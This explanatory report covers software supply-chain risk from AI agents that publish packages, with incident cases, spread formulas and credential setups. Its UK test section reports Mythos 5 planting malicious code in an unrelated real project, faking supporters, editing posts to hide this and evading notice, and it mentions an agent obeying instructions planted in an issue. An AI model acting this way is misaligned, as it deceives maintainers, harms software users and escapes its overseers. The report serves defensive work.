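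The only change from the previous release to the unauthorized one was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the user had not asked for. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before the maintainers replaced it. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. npm 12 would have blocked the script by default.

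People disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, warned that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with wide access to the machine. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that the impact was low because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. The advisory also rates the severity as low. That seems fair for the damage done, but whoever held the token could have published anything. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably demonstrating the weakness rather than trying to do harm.

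StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, without anyone needing to understand what the code did. Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated workflow through trusted publishing and carried provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built. This release came from a user account and had no attestations. It remained the current version for nearly eight hours after the alert.

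### A malicious contribution during a UK test

The second case is the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise.

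Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent had searched the web for terms from the fictional network it was supposed to break into and found a real project that happened to match. It reasoned that a computer in the exercise would automatically install the project's next update, so it proposed a genuine-looking bug fix with harmful code hidden inside. It then used invented identities to vouch for the fix and press the maintainer to accept it. If the maintainer had accepted, the project's next release would have carried the harmful code to its users.

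An outside GitHub user noticed suspicious instructions in a related issue, tried the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer, who rejected the contribution. The agent responded by editing its earlier posts to look harmless. The institute learned of the activity separately on July 28, when its security team saw traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

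The institute found no resulting harm, although some code ran on other people's systems. The GitHub user's test briefly gave the agent control inside the container. In another run, an agent's code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, but did not break out of them.

Mistakes in the test contributed to agents going out of bounds. In the two most serious runs, the instructions wrongly put the intended first target off limits, so the agent had reason to think the exercise had no permitted solution. The institute doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The institute also hadn't told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, because it wasn't clear at the time that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

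Maintainers normally judge a stranger's contribution partly by who else supports it, and this agent faked that support. The outside user found the problem by running the code in isolation, which takes more work than reading comments and is hard to do for every contribution.

| Case | Route | First visible sign | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| react-codeshift | Invented name in copied skills | Error saying that the package does not exist | None known; a researcher registered the name first |
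| Claude Code settings files | Secrets in published archives | Settings file in the list of files to publish | Credentials exposed in 30 packages; no known misuse |
| PromptMink commit | Bad dependency | Known malware among the new indirect dependencies | Attackers gained access to cryptocurrency wallets; losses unknown |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Manipulated agent, then a stolen publishing token | Instructions in an issue title; later, a release from an unusual account | About 4,000 downloads of a release that added unwanted software |
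| UK AI Security Institute test | Malicious code offered to a project | Suspicious instructions in a related issue | No lasting harm found; code ran in isolated containers |

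## Estimating how far one release spreads

The unauthorized Cline release got about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, while react-codeshift got between one and four a day. An operator can predict much of this difference before giving an agent the right to publish a package. A first estimate needs three numbers:

direct downloads = installs per minute × share of installs that take the newest version × minutes exposed

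Installs per minute is the package's normal traffic. The share leaves out projects that pin the package. The minutes exposed, or exposure window, run from when a release becomes installable until somebody blocks or removes it.

### The LiteLLM example

PyPI's figures for the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 illustrate how the terms combine. LiteLLM usually had 1,700 installs a minute, so it would normally have had about 258,000 during the 152 minutes of exposure. Users downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times, so about 46% of installs took the newest version.

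The table below changes the terms one or two at a time. In two rows, half of the users have a cooldown, an installer setting that ignores releases younger than a chosen age. The last two rows assume that tide-tables gets 50,000 installs a week, or about five a minute, and that its users pin as often as LiteLLM's do.

| Case | Installs a minute | Share taking the newest version | Minutes exposed | Downloads |
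|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, as it happened | 1,700 | 46% | 152 | 119,000 |
| LiteLLM, blocked after ten minutes | 1,700 | 46% | 10 | 7,800 |
| LiteLLM, half of users on a cooldown | 1,700 | 23% | 152 | 59,500 |
| LiteLLM, both changes | 1,700 | 23% | 10 | 3,900 |
| tide-tables, same exposure | 5 | 46% | 152 | 350 |
| tide-tables, unnoticed for two days | 5 | 46% | 2,880 | 6,600 |

The cooldown rows are probably too optimistic because they are based on the assumption that users with a cooldown pin no more often than anyone else, when careful users are likely to do both. The last row shows how much a slow response can increase downloads. If an agent publishes a bad version of tide-tables on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Sunday, that version gets almost as many downloads as a bad version of LiteLLM, which has 340 times the traffic, would get in ten minutes.

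The 46% is a rough figure. The security company Trend Micro reported 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads in a single day, or about 2,370 a minute. At that rate, only 33% of installs took the newest version. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that reported the malware, counts 46,996 malicious downloads in PyPI's public logs, but over an exposure of only 46 minutes, which would put the share at 60%. PyPI's later figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes for the exposure is probably better, because it comes from the people who blocked the release, while FutureSearch published its count the day after the attack.

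This uncertainty is less of a problem for a forecast, which uses the product of the traffic figure and the calculated share. If the traffic figure is too high, the share comes out too low, and the errors cancel. For LiteLLM, the product was about 780 malicious downloads a minute. The operator of another package can measure the equivalent rate by checking how many downloads the package's last routine release got in the first few hours.

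Counting the projects that accept new versions is a poor substitute for counting installs. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. The share of installs that took a malicious version was about half that, presumably because many installs happen in applications with lockfiles.

### How long a bad release stays available

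The same attackers compromised Telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after LiteLLM. The compromised release was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, 46% longer than LiteLLM's. If the same share of installs were unpinned, Telnyx would still have needed about 1,160 installs a minute to match LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads.

The first report about Telnyx reached PyPI after 1 hour and 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 19 minutes for LiteLLM. A popular package has more users to harm, but also more who might notice a fault. The terms of the formula therefore aren't independent, and multiplying a popular package's traffic by a small package's exposure will overestimate the spread. Two attacks are too few to show how strong the effect is.

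LiteLLM's attackers also made a programming error that shortened the exposure. Their code kept starting copies of itself until the machine stopped working, and Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed the theft otherwise. People would notice an agent's mistake just as quickly if it crashed every harbor website, but they might take longer to notice one that listed high water 20 minutes too late in a few ports, which malware scanners aren't designed to detect.

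For quiet mistakes, ordinary security flaws are a better guide than malware, because most of them are also accidents. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,515 known vulnerabilities in npm packages and found that, on average, about 4 years and 11 months passed between the first vulnerable version and the fix. The formula is of little use over such a long period, because the same machines install the package repeatedly. The number of systems running the flawed code at any one time would be more useful.

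### Packages that nobody uses yet

A new package has no normal traffic to multiply, only the 60 to 100 first-day downloads that Eriksen attributes to mirrors and scanners. Even established packages may have hardly any users. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) randomly sampled 997 of the 10,000 most recently updated npm packages, leaving out the most popular ones, and found that 28.4% had no downloads in the previous month.

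When an agent publishes a package under a new name, scanners and few others will usually download it, as happened with Mythos 5. The exception is a name that people or agents are already trying to install, such as huggingface-cli, which got about 330 downloads a day. Before an agent registers a new name, its operator should search public code and documentation for that name.

### Downloads and affected systems

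A download count can be far higher than the number of affected machines, because build servers download the same release repeatedly. Data from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025, can be used to estimate the difference. Its November version created a public GitHub repository for the data it stole each time it ran. *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, by the security company Wiz, traces more than 29,000 of these repositories to about 12,000 machines, or about 2.4 runs per machine. At the same ratio, LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads would mean about 50,000 machines, but that is only a guess, because the ratio comes from a different registry and counts runs instead of downloads.

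Some machines also download a bad release without running the harmful part. The LiteLLM attackers published two versions. According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever Python started, including during installation. Version 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which many users don't need. Version 1.82.7 made up about 31% of the downloads that FutureSearch counted, and the malware probably never ran on many of the machines that downloaded it.

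Other effects make the count too low. When a company's cache passes one copy to hundreds of employees, the registry counts only one download. Copies can also move to another registry. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reports that in November 2025 an automatic process copied an infected package from npm into Maven, the main registry for Java. The attackers had not touched Maven themselves.

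### What dependent packages add

Most popular packages reach their users through other packages. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among the roughly 677,000 packages on npm in April 2018. It defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or through a chain. The average package reached about 230 others, and each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086. Among maintainers, 391 could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 together could affect more than half of npm.

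A newer measurement by He and colleagues covers 1.57 million npm packages and 7.9 million dependencies as of September 2023. It takes popularity into account by measuring impact in downloads:

impact of a package = downloads of all packages that would pick up its new release ÷ downloads of all packages on npm

If the packages that would pick up a new tide-tables release accounted for 30,000 of every million npm downloads, tide-tables would have an impact of 3%. The 1,000 packages with the highest impact averaged 1.93%. npm had about 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so a bad release of a package with that average impact could affect about 230 million downloads a day.

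That figure is close to a worst case. It assumes that all projects accept new versions automatically, yet 44% of the GitHub repositories that He and colleagues sampled had a lockfile. A single installation of a large application also counts as hundreds of downloads, one for each package in it.

Adding this indirect reach to the result of the first formula would count some installs twice. When someone installs a program that depends on LiteLLM, PyPI also records a download of LiteLLM, so the 1,700 installs a minute already include the indirect ones. The dependency network shows who will receive a release and why a package that few people have heard of can be downloaded so often. For example, a maintainer of tide-tables may think of it as a tool for a few harbors and then discover that a popular travel website's software depends on it.

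The number of indirect routes varies between registries. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The npm projects needed an average of 83.7 packages, including those that only their developers use, and the PyPI projects needed 10.2. The samples are small and the projects within each registry differ widely, but the gap is large.

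PyPI releases can also spread indirectly, through other packages' dependencies. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) checked the dependencies of 378,573 PyPI packages against a list of only 67 known vulnerabilities. Of these packages, 141,044, or 37%, allowed a vulnerable version somewhere among their dependencies. Many of them will still install with a fixed version, because pip prefers the newest one.

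### Spread through stolen credentials

A bad release can also lead to further bad releases if it steals publishing credentials. The LiteLLM attack was one step in such a chain. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reports that in March 2026 attackers altered 76 of the 77 versions of a build tool for Trivy, a popular security scanner. Projects that ran the scanner exposed their credentials, and PyPI traces the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx to a token exposed this way.

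People directed that chain, but a worm can do the same automatically. The mathematics is that of a branching process, which also describes the early spread of a disease. The important quantity is the average number of further packages that each infected package leads to, usually written R:

R = machines that run the infected release × share of those machines with a usable publishing credential × packages that each credential can publish

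Only credentials the worm has not already stolen count. Suppose 200 machines run an infected version of tide-tables, one in 200 holds such a credential, and each credential covers three packages, so R is 3. If the other packages are similar, the three infected packages lead to nine and then 27, until the worm runs out of new machines or credentials. If PyPI blocks each infected release after only 50 machines have run it, R falls to 0.75. When R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) packages, including the first, or four in this case.

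Real outbreaks are less regular, because a few packages have far more users than the rest. Most infected packages don't infect any others, and an outbreak can end early by chance even if R is above 1.

#### The September 2025 worm

Shai-Hulud searched each infected machine for credentials and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that maintainer's packages. The first infected package appeared on September 14 at 17:58 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack*. Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites a count of more than 500.

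The worm probably didn't start from one package, so its spread to 187 packages in two days doesn't necessarily mean an R well above 1. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) concludes that the attacker also used npm tokens stolen in an earlier attack, in August. The worm could therefore have had many starting points, and the attacker may have directly caused some of the growth that looks like self-replication.

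#### The November 2025 worm

A second version appeared on November 24 and could infect up to 100 packages with each stolen token. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, the last published at 18:00 UTC that day.

The total number of infected packages doesn't show whether R was ever above 1. In an outbreak that has ended, each infected package except the starting ones got the infection from one earlier package, so the average number of further infections per package is always below 1. The 796 packages could have come from eight stolen tokens, each used to infect about 100 packages, without the worm ever spreading from one maintainer to another.

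The worm passed between maintainers at least sometimes. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* lists the software company Zapier among those that caught it from a malicious package, and Zapier's own packages then became infected. But PostHog, another early victim, was a separate starting point, because the attacker stole its token through a malicious code contribution. R was probably above 1 on the morning of November 24, but calculating it would require a record of which infections caused which others.

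The end of the outbreak fits the model better. Two packages, from Postman and AsyncAPI, caused more than 60% of the infections that Wiz could trace. Infections fell sharply after the affected companies and npm removed the malicious versions, the last of them at 11:46 UTC. The worm had lost the machines that were running infected releases, which are the first term of the equation. It still had working credentials, since more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens were valid a week later.

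Machines continued to leak data for another month, into 100 to 200 new repositories a day. Wiz traced more than 90% of these late infections to a malicious extension for code editors, which nobody had replaced with a newer version, and about 5% to old copies in companies' caches. The worm was still running on these machines but apparently no longer infecting new npm packages.

The harm from stolen credentials can also come much later. In December, thieves took about $7 million through a malicious update to the Trust Wallet browser extension. Trust Wallet says it has "high confidence" that the theft is likely related to the November worm, which had leaked the credentials for publishing the extension.

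npm has since become harder for this kind of worm. Wiz found that 99% of the November infections began with an install script, which npm 12 blocks by default. GitHub's staged publishing also makes a stolen token less useful, but maintainers have to choose it themselves. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes further waves of a related worm in May 2026.

R is zero for most agent mistakes, such as a wrong tide calculation, because they don't expose or steal credentials. R matters when a release contains a publishing token or, like Mythos 5's package, collects credentials from the machines that install it.

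### What changes when an agent publishes

The formula gives the reach of one bad release, but an agent could raise the number of releases. An agent that publishes ten times as often, with the same chance of a mistake each time, would cause ten times as much harm in a year. Automation can produce releases in bulk. In three of Santos-Grueiro's samples, three packages accounted for 60% to 71% of npm releases. This doesn't show that agents were responsible. Nor does it show that frequent releases are worse, since smaller releases may be easier to check.

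Speed matters most when one credential covers many packages. A person who updates 100 packages by hand may notice a problem after the second or third. The November worm published infected versions of up to 100 packages in one operation, and an agent with the same token could repeat an honest mistake just as fast. But an agent that watches for error reports could also publish a corrected version within minutes. No one seems to have measured how agents affect the exposure window.

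Agents may also change how software gets installed. An agent that starts each task on an empty machine and installs packages without a lockfile will get the newest version every time, which raises both the number of downloads and the share that are unpinned. Automated systems already account for many of the infections from a bad release. Only 23% of the November infections that Wiz examined were on developers' own machines, and most of the rest were on build servers, but Wiz did not count agents separately. The downloads of react-codeshift are more direct evidence that agents install packages nobody has checked, but there are only a few a day. Nobody appears to have measured how many of LiteLLM's unpinned installs came from agents.

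Without such measurements, an operator can start from the package's existing traffic and check how the estimate changes with a longer exposure and a higher unpinned share. The estimate should cover every package the agent's credential can publish. If the token for tide-tables also works for the maintainer's popular calendar library, that library may account for most of the risk.

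## Deciding who may publish and with what credentials

The number of packages an agent's mistake can affect depends on the credential the agent holds. A registry decides who can open an account and what credentials the account can create. The agent's operator then decides which of those credentials, if any, to give the agent.

### What account checks prove

Most registries ask a new publisher to confirm an email address. This proves that whoever signed up could read mail sent to that address at the time. An AI agent with a mailbox can open the confirmation link as easily as a person can. If the address's domain later expires, the domain's next owner may be able to reset the account's password.

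Bot checks test whether a person is signing up. PyPI's checks delayed Mythos 5 but did not stop it. Repeated failures are still a useful warning, because few honest newcomers keep trying to sign up for hours. Bot checks do not stop an agent from using an account that a person opened years earlier, which is the more common arrangement.

Two-factor authentication stops someone who has only the password. In its most familiar form, an app calculates a six-digit code from a stored secret and the current time. Any program with the secret can do the same calculation, so the code is less reliable as evidence that a person is present. PyPI already required a second factor when Mythos 5 published there, so the model presumably set one up for itself.

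A hardware key that someone has to touch would be harder for an agent to use. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) recommends passkeys or similar methods for new npm setups. These also resist phishing, since they work only on the genuine website. But no second factor shows that the publisher's computer is free of malware. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign against maintainers of very popular JavaScript packages. A polite but oddly urgent contact asked the newsletter's author to install "review software" from a direct link. According to a guide by the software company Evil Martians, the maintainer of Axios, a popular package, fell for a fake job interview and installed fake Zoom plugins that stole the tokens on the machine.

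A name prefix such as @harbor is better evidence of who is publishing than a name without one, since outsiders cannot use it. But on npm, an organization's name goes to whoever claims it first, so the prefix alone doesn't prove that the publisher is a harbor. Maven Central, the main Java registry, asks publishers who want a name based on a web domain to prove that they control it. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, reviews requests to reserve a prefix and marks the packages that use it.

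A release can be malicious even when it carries a well-known owner's prefix. On June 1, 2026, attackers published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm under @redhat-cloud-services, a prefix owned by the software company Red Hat. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* traces the attack to a maintainer's hijacked account.

All of these checks concern the account. If a verified company puts an agent in charge of its releases, the agent passes them all, whatever the registry's terms require of automated accounts, and its faulty releases are published under the company's name.

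### How trusted publishing works

A stored token works for anyone who has a copy, and it often grants more access than its task requires, according to npm's documentation. In the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, a single stolen npm token was enough to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key*.

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. A service such as GitHub Actions, which runs build workflows on GitHub's computers, vouches for the workflow each time it publishes. The documentation from npm and the account by Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, give these steps:

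1. In the package's settings on npm, the maintainer enters the GitHub owner, the repository and the filename of the workflow that may publish. The maintainer can also name a GitHub "environment", a set of rules that a job must satisfy before it runs.
2. Somebody starts the workflow, usually by adding a version tag such as "v2.4.1" to the repository.
3. GitHub gives the running job a signed identity token that names its repository and workflow. Only a job with a particular permission, "id-token: write", can request one.
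4. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes, and the job uses it to upload the release. npm normally adds a provenance attestation when both the package and the repository are public.

An npm package can have several trusted publishing configurations, and matching any one of them is enough to publish, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A forgotten configuration therefore weakens the package's security, however strict the others are.

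With trusted publishing, a settings file that leaks into an archive contains no publishing token that someone could use a month later. But npm continues to accept ordinary tokens until the maintainer selects "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens". Cline's maintainers were already using trusted publishing when someone released version 2.3.0 with a stolen token.

NuGet uses a similar exchange. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening NuGet Supply Chain Security* (2026), a developer, Friedrich von Never, writes that NuGet's trust settings are not limited to particular packages, so anyone with access to one of his repositories could publish all of his packages.

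### What an agent inside the workflow can still do

The exchange verifies which workflow requested publication, but not that the code is correct or that anyone wanted a release. If an agent commits a wrong tide calculation and the maintainer tags a new version, the workflow publishes the error. An agent with write access may be able to publish without the maintainer, because GitHub by default lets everyone with that access create tags, and in many projects a tag starts a release.

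An agent that can edit workflows has even more power. In the Red Hat attack, the intruders used the hijacked account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. Protecting the main branch did not stop them, because npm's settings specify a workflow filename but not a branch. An agent that tries to repair a failing release by rewriting its workflow on a side branch could publish untested code the same way.

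Code that runs inside the publishing job can also take the credential. Attackers extracted a short-lived token from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, although npm's documentation describes such tokens as impossible to extract or reuse. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for software supply chains, explains that hostile code entered the release workflow through a shared cache and read the identity token from the machine's memory. The code then published 84 malicious packages directly, bypassing the workflow's rules about when to publish. A manipulated agent that could run commands in that job would have the same opportunity. Later, in August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid attestations, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

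GitHub has closed some of these routes. It reports that since June 2026, workflows that untrusted users can trigger have had only read access to the shared cache. npm also now rejects identity tokens from runs started by an issue comment, which protects projects whose agents answer comments. The announcement doesn't mention runs started by a new issue, like those of Cline's agent.

### Tighter rules in 2026

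Several changes in 2026 limited what a thief or a careless agent can do with an account or a stored credential.

| Date | Registry | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | npm | High-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code |
| July 31, 2026 | npm | Tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer manage accounts, packages or organizations |
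| August 17, 2026 | NuGet | New publishing keys last at most 30 days, down from 365 |
| September 18, 2026 | npm | Maintainers can create tokens that stage releases but cannot publish them directly |
| November 1, 2026 | NuGet | All keys created before August 17 expire |
| Around January 2027 (planned) | npm | Tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer publish directly |

The 72-hour period gives a maintainer time to recover a hijacked account before the thief can publish from it. It doesn't help against a stolen publishing token, because the thief can publish without changing the account's email address. If an agent working in the maintainer's browser updates that address, the period could also delay the next legitimate fix by three days unless another maintainer publishes it.

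NuGet's shorter key lifetime mainly helps with leaks that nobody notices. A key that leaks at a random point in its life stays usable for half that life on average, which is about six months for a 365-day key and 15 days for a 30-day key. Leaks aren't always the publisher's fault. In July 2026, RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, disclosed that its delivery network had sent one account's key to another user, as Nesbitt notes. But 15 days is long enough for someone who is already looking for keys. Microsoft cites an attack on the tool Nx Console in which users activated the malicious version 6,000 times in 36 minutes, and concedes that the new limit doesn't make keys safe.

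Short token lifetimes may also encourage overly broad permissions. A developer named Cornelissen told Socket that people who keep having to replace tokens will give them too much access, because that is easier than choosing packages one by one. Operators can avoid this by recording each token's permissions and copying them to its replacement.

npm's planned change for January will make the biggest difference to agents. After it, a token that bypasses two-factor authentication will still be able to read private packages and stage a release, but a person will have to approve the release. Operators whose agents publish with such tokens need to change the setup before then. The failure will be obvious, since npm will reject the upload, but an agent might respond by looking for another credential.

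### The repository-name flaw

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry correctly recording which repository it trusts. The security company Bloom Security found that npm recorded the repository by name, for example harbor/tide-tables. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check that number. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, the old name could become available, and a stranger who claimed it could publish the package without stealing any credentials.

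Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Most were probably little used, since together they had just over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), a package was vulnerable only if the named repository had never published a version of it to npm. An agent could have made a package vulnerable by accident, for example by setting up trusted publishing and then renaming the repository before the first release.

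Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced the repair on October 2. A new configuration now expires unless the workflow publishes successfully within 48 hours. That first publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity, and moving to a different repository requires a new configuration.

Zorz points out that GitHub's statement leaves open whether this also applies to configurations used to publish before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw. A maintainer with an older configuration can delete and recreate it, then publish within two days. An agent may overlook this deadline when it prepares a dozen packages on Friday for release the following week. The configurations will all have expired by then, and the first sign will be a failed upload.

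### Keeping the agent away from the upload

The safest default is to give an agent no publishing credential. An agent can write and test a new version of tide-tables without one. Keeping credentials off its machine also protects them from malicious packages, which could read any token stored there. Bloom estimates that agents on developers' computers install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies.

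This default fails when the agent finds a credential the operator forgot, such as the token in the maintainer's configuration file, or when it can start a workflow that publishes. The failure shows up as an unplanned release. To catch a forgotten token earlier, an operator can run "npm whoami" in the agent's environment, which shows an account name if a stored token is present. The command doesn't check for trusted publishing, so the agent may still be able to publish through a workflow even if no account appears.

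An agent that has to prepare releases can use an npm token that lets it stage them but not publish them directly. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that such a token can still mark versions as deprecated and move labels such as "latest". That label determines which version most new users install, so an agent could send them back to an old, vulnerable version of tide-tables without uploading anything. A "latest" label on a version other than the newest stable one would be a sign of this.

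Trusted publishing is safer here. Maintainers can limit a configuration to staging, and it cannot move labels unless they turn on a separate permission, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). Staging works only for packages that already exist, so a person has to publish the first version either way.

An agent can rehearse the whole upload on a test registry. PyPI runs one called TestPyPI, but it is public, so a password uploaded there has still leaked. A company can run a private registry instead. Upload tools send packages to the public registry by default, so the usual mistake is to omit the private registry's address or get it wrong, which makes the release public. If nobody has claimed a private package's name on the public registry, a stranger can register it there, and a computer that searches both registries may install the stranger's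 package. On npm, a company can prevent this by naming its packages with a prefix it owns.

If an npm package should never be public, adding the line "private": true to its configuration file makes npm refuse to publish it. An agent can delete that line, so a network rule that allows downloads but blocks uploads gives stronger protection. Operators can be wrong about what an agent can reach, as when Anthropic and Irregular both thought that Mythos 5 was offline, so the operator should test the rule by attempting an upload from the agent's machine.

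Listing the files to include keeps most accidental contents out of the archive, including Claude Code's settings file. In an npm package, the list goes in the "files" field of package.json. The list fails if it includes a whole folder and the agent later saves a password there, or if it omits something the program needs. Printing the names of the files in the archive reveals an unexpected file, but not a password inside an expected one. Installing the archive in an empty folder and running the program usually reveals a missing file.

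A dry run builds the package without uploading it. When Powell (2026) moved a .NET project to trusted publishing, he separated the question of whether he could create the package from whether the workflow could prove its identity to NuGet. A dry run tests only the first. On npm, a misspelled workflow name goes unnoticed until the first real upload, because npm doesn't check the settings when the maintainer saves them. A dry run is also no use if the agent changes a file afterwards. To prevent this, the operator can keep the archive from the dry run, record its hash and upload that file. A different hash on the registry then shows that something changed.

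### An example configuration

Suppose an agent maintains the JavaScript version of tide-tables, and a human maintainer remains responsible for releases. The setup below adapts the one Evil Martians recommends for npm packages, adding a GitHub environment and limits on the agent.

| Setting | Choice for tide-tables |
|---|---|
| Agent's access to GitHub | It can propose changes but cannot merge them, edit workflows or create version tags |
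| Agent's machine | It holds no npm token and no browser session of the maintainer's |
| Trusted publisher on npm | Repository harbor/tide-tables, workflow publish.yaml, environment "release" |
| Rights of that configuration | It can stage releases, but cannot publish directly or move the "latest" label |
| Other access to the package | npm requires two-factor authentication and rejects tokens |
| "release" environment | It accepts only version tags, which only administrators can create |
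| Build job | It installs dependencies, builds the package and cannot request an identity token |
| Publishing job | It installs no packages, uses no cache and stages the finished build |
| Files in the archive | The built program and the tide data |

The maintainer should approve the first staged release within 48 hours of creating the trusted-publisher configuration, so that it doesn't expire.

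Suppose someone hides instructions in an issue and the agent follows them. It tries to publish, but npm rejects the attempt because the agent has no credential. It tries to create a version tag, and GitHub rejects that too. Each rejection leaves an error in the agent's log. The operator should set the agent to stop at the first error, because an agent that keeps going may search for another way in, as Mythos 5 did. The environment also blocks the method used in the Red Hat attack, since a workflow on a temporary branch doesn't meet the environment's rules. However, an attacker who hijacked an administrator account could change those rules.

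A malicious package in the build job is harder to stop. It cannot request an identity token, but it can alter the program before the publishing job picks it up. The altered program then waits in the queue with the right name and workflow. Evil Martians acknowledges that an attacker can wait for the maintainer's next release. The maintainer can catch the change by building the same version on a clean machine and comparing the two archives, if the build gives identical results each time.

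If the agent itself miscalculates the time of high water by 20 minutes, the faulty release still reaches the queue, even though every setting in the table works as intended. The project's tests might catch the error if they compare the results with published tide tables. Otherwise, the person who approves the release has to catch it.

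## Scanning and human approval before release

Before a registry makes an upload public, it can scan the files automatically or wait for a person to approve them. npm introduced both checks in 2026. It scans every new release, but maintainers decide whether to use human approval.

### How npm's scan works

GitHub announced npm's malware scan on July 28, 2026. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, npm now checks each new release and then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. This typically takes about five minutes, but it can take 15 minutes or more at busy times or for large packages. If npm blocks a release, the publisher may get a notification and a chance to appeal.

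The scan reduces the exposure window to zero for the releases it blocks, which no later measure can do, but it delays the releases it misses by only five minutes and does not limit how far they spread.

The delay before a new version becomes available can lead an agent to publish the same code twice. Suppose an agent publishes version 2.4.1 of the JavaScript package tide-tables and immediately tries to install it as a test. npm can't find the version yet, so the agent assumes the upload failed and publishes the same code as 2.4.2. A few minutes later, both versions are public. GitHub advises publishers to make their automation allow for the delay.

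While the scan is pending, a maintainer who notices a mistake can't use npm's commands to withdraw or deprecate the release. Someone who has just uploaded a password has to wait until the file is public before withdrawing it, and should cancel the password in the meantime.

### False alarms

npm was already scanning every package version before July, but it didn't make releases wait for the result. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that people publish more than 30,000 npm packages a day and that hundreds of these contain malicious code. A person confirmed each detection before npm acted. GitHub explained that even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day.

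An example with invented error rates shows why. Suppose 300 of 30,000 daily uploads are malicious, and the scanner detects 90% of those but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 270 correct alarms and 297 false ones, and misses 30 malicious uploads. Just over half of its alarms are false, even though it clears 99% of harmless uploads, because there are 99 harmless uploads for every malicious one.

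The result depends heavily on how common malware is. The malware-tracking site OpenSourceMalware reported around 46 malicious npm packages a day earlier in 2026, far below GitHub's "hundreds". The table keeps the 90% detection rate and changes the other two assumptions.

| Malicious uploads a day | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
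| 300 | 1% | 270 | 297 | 48% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| 46 | 1% | 41 | 300 | 12% |
| 46 | 0.1% | 41 | 30 | 58% |

If reviewers spent ten minutes on each alarm in the first row, npm would need about 12 of them working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scan but argues that nobody can review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes. It concludes that npm must now be blocking packages automatically, which GitHub had considered too disruptive in April. It also sees the new declaration for legitimate tools that resemble malware as a sign that GitHub expects false alarms.

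The two GitHub statements may be compatible. npm could clear most packages in five minutes, hold doubtful ones for a person and automatically block only near-certain cases, such as exact copies of known malware. But the July announcement doesn't explain who or what decides to block a package. OpenSourceMalware also found no start date, detection rate, false alarm rate or time limit for appeals in it, so outsiders cannot tell how well the scan works.

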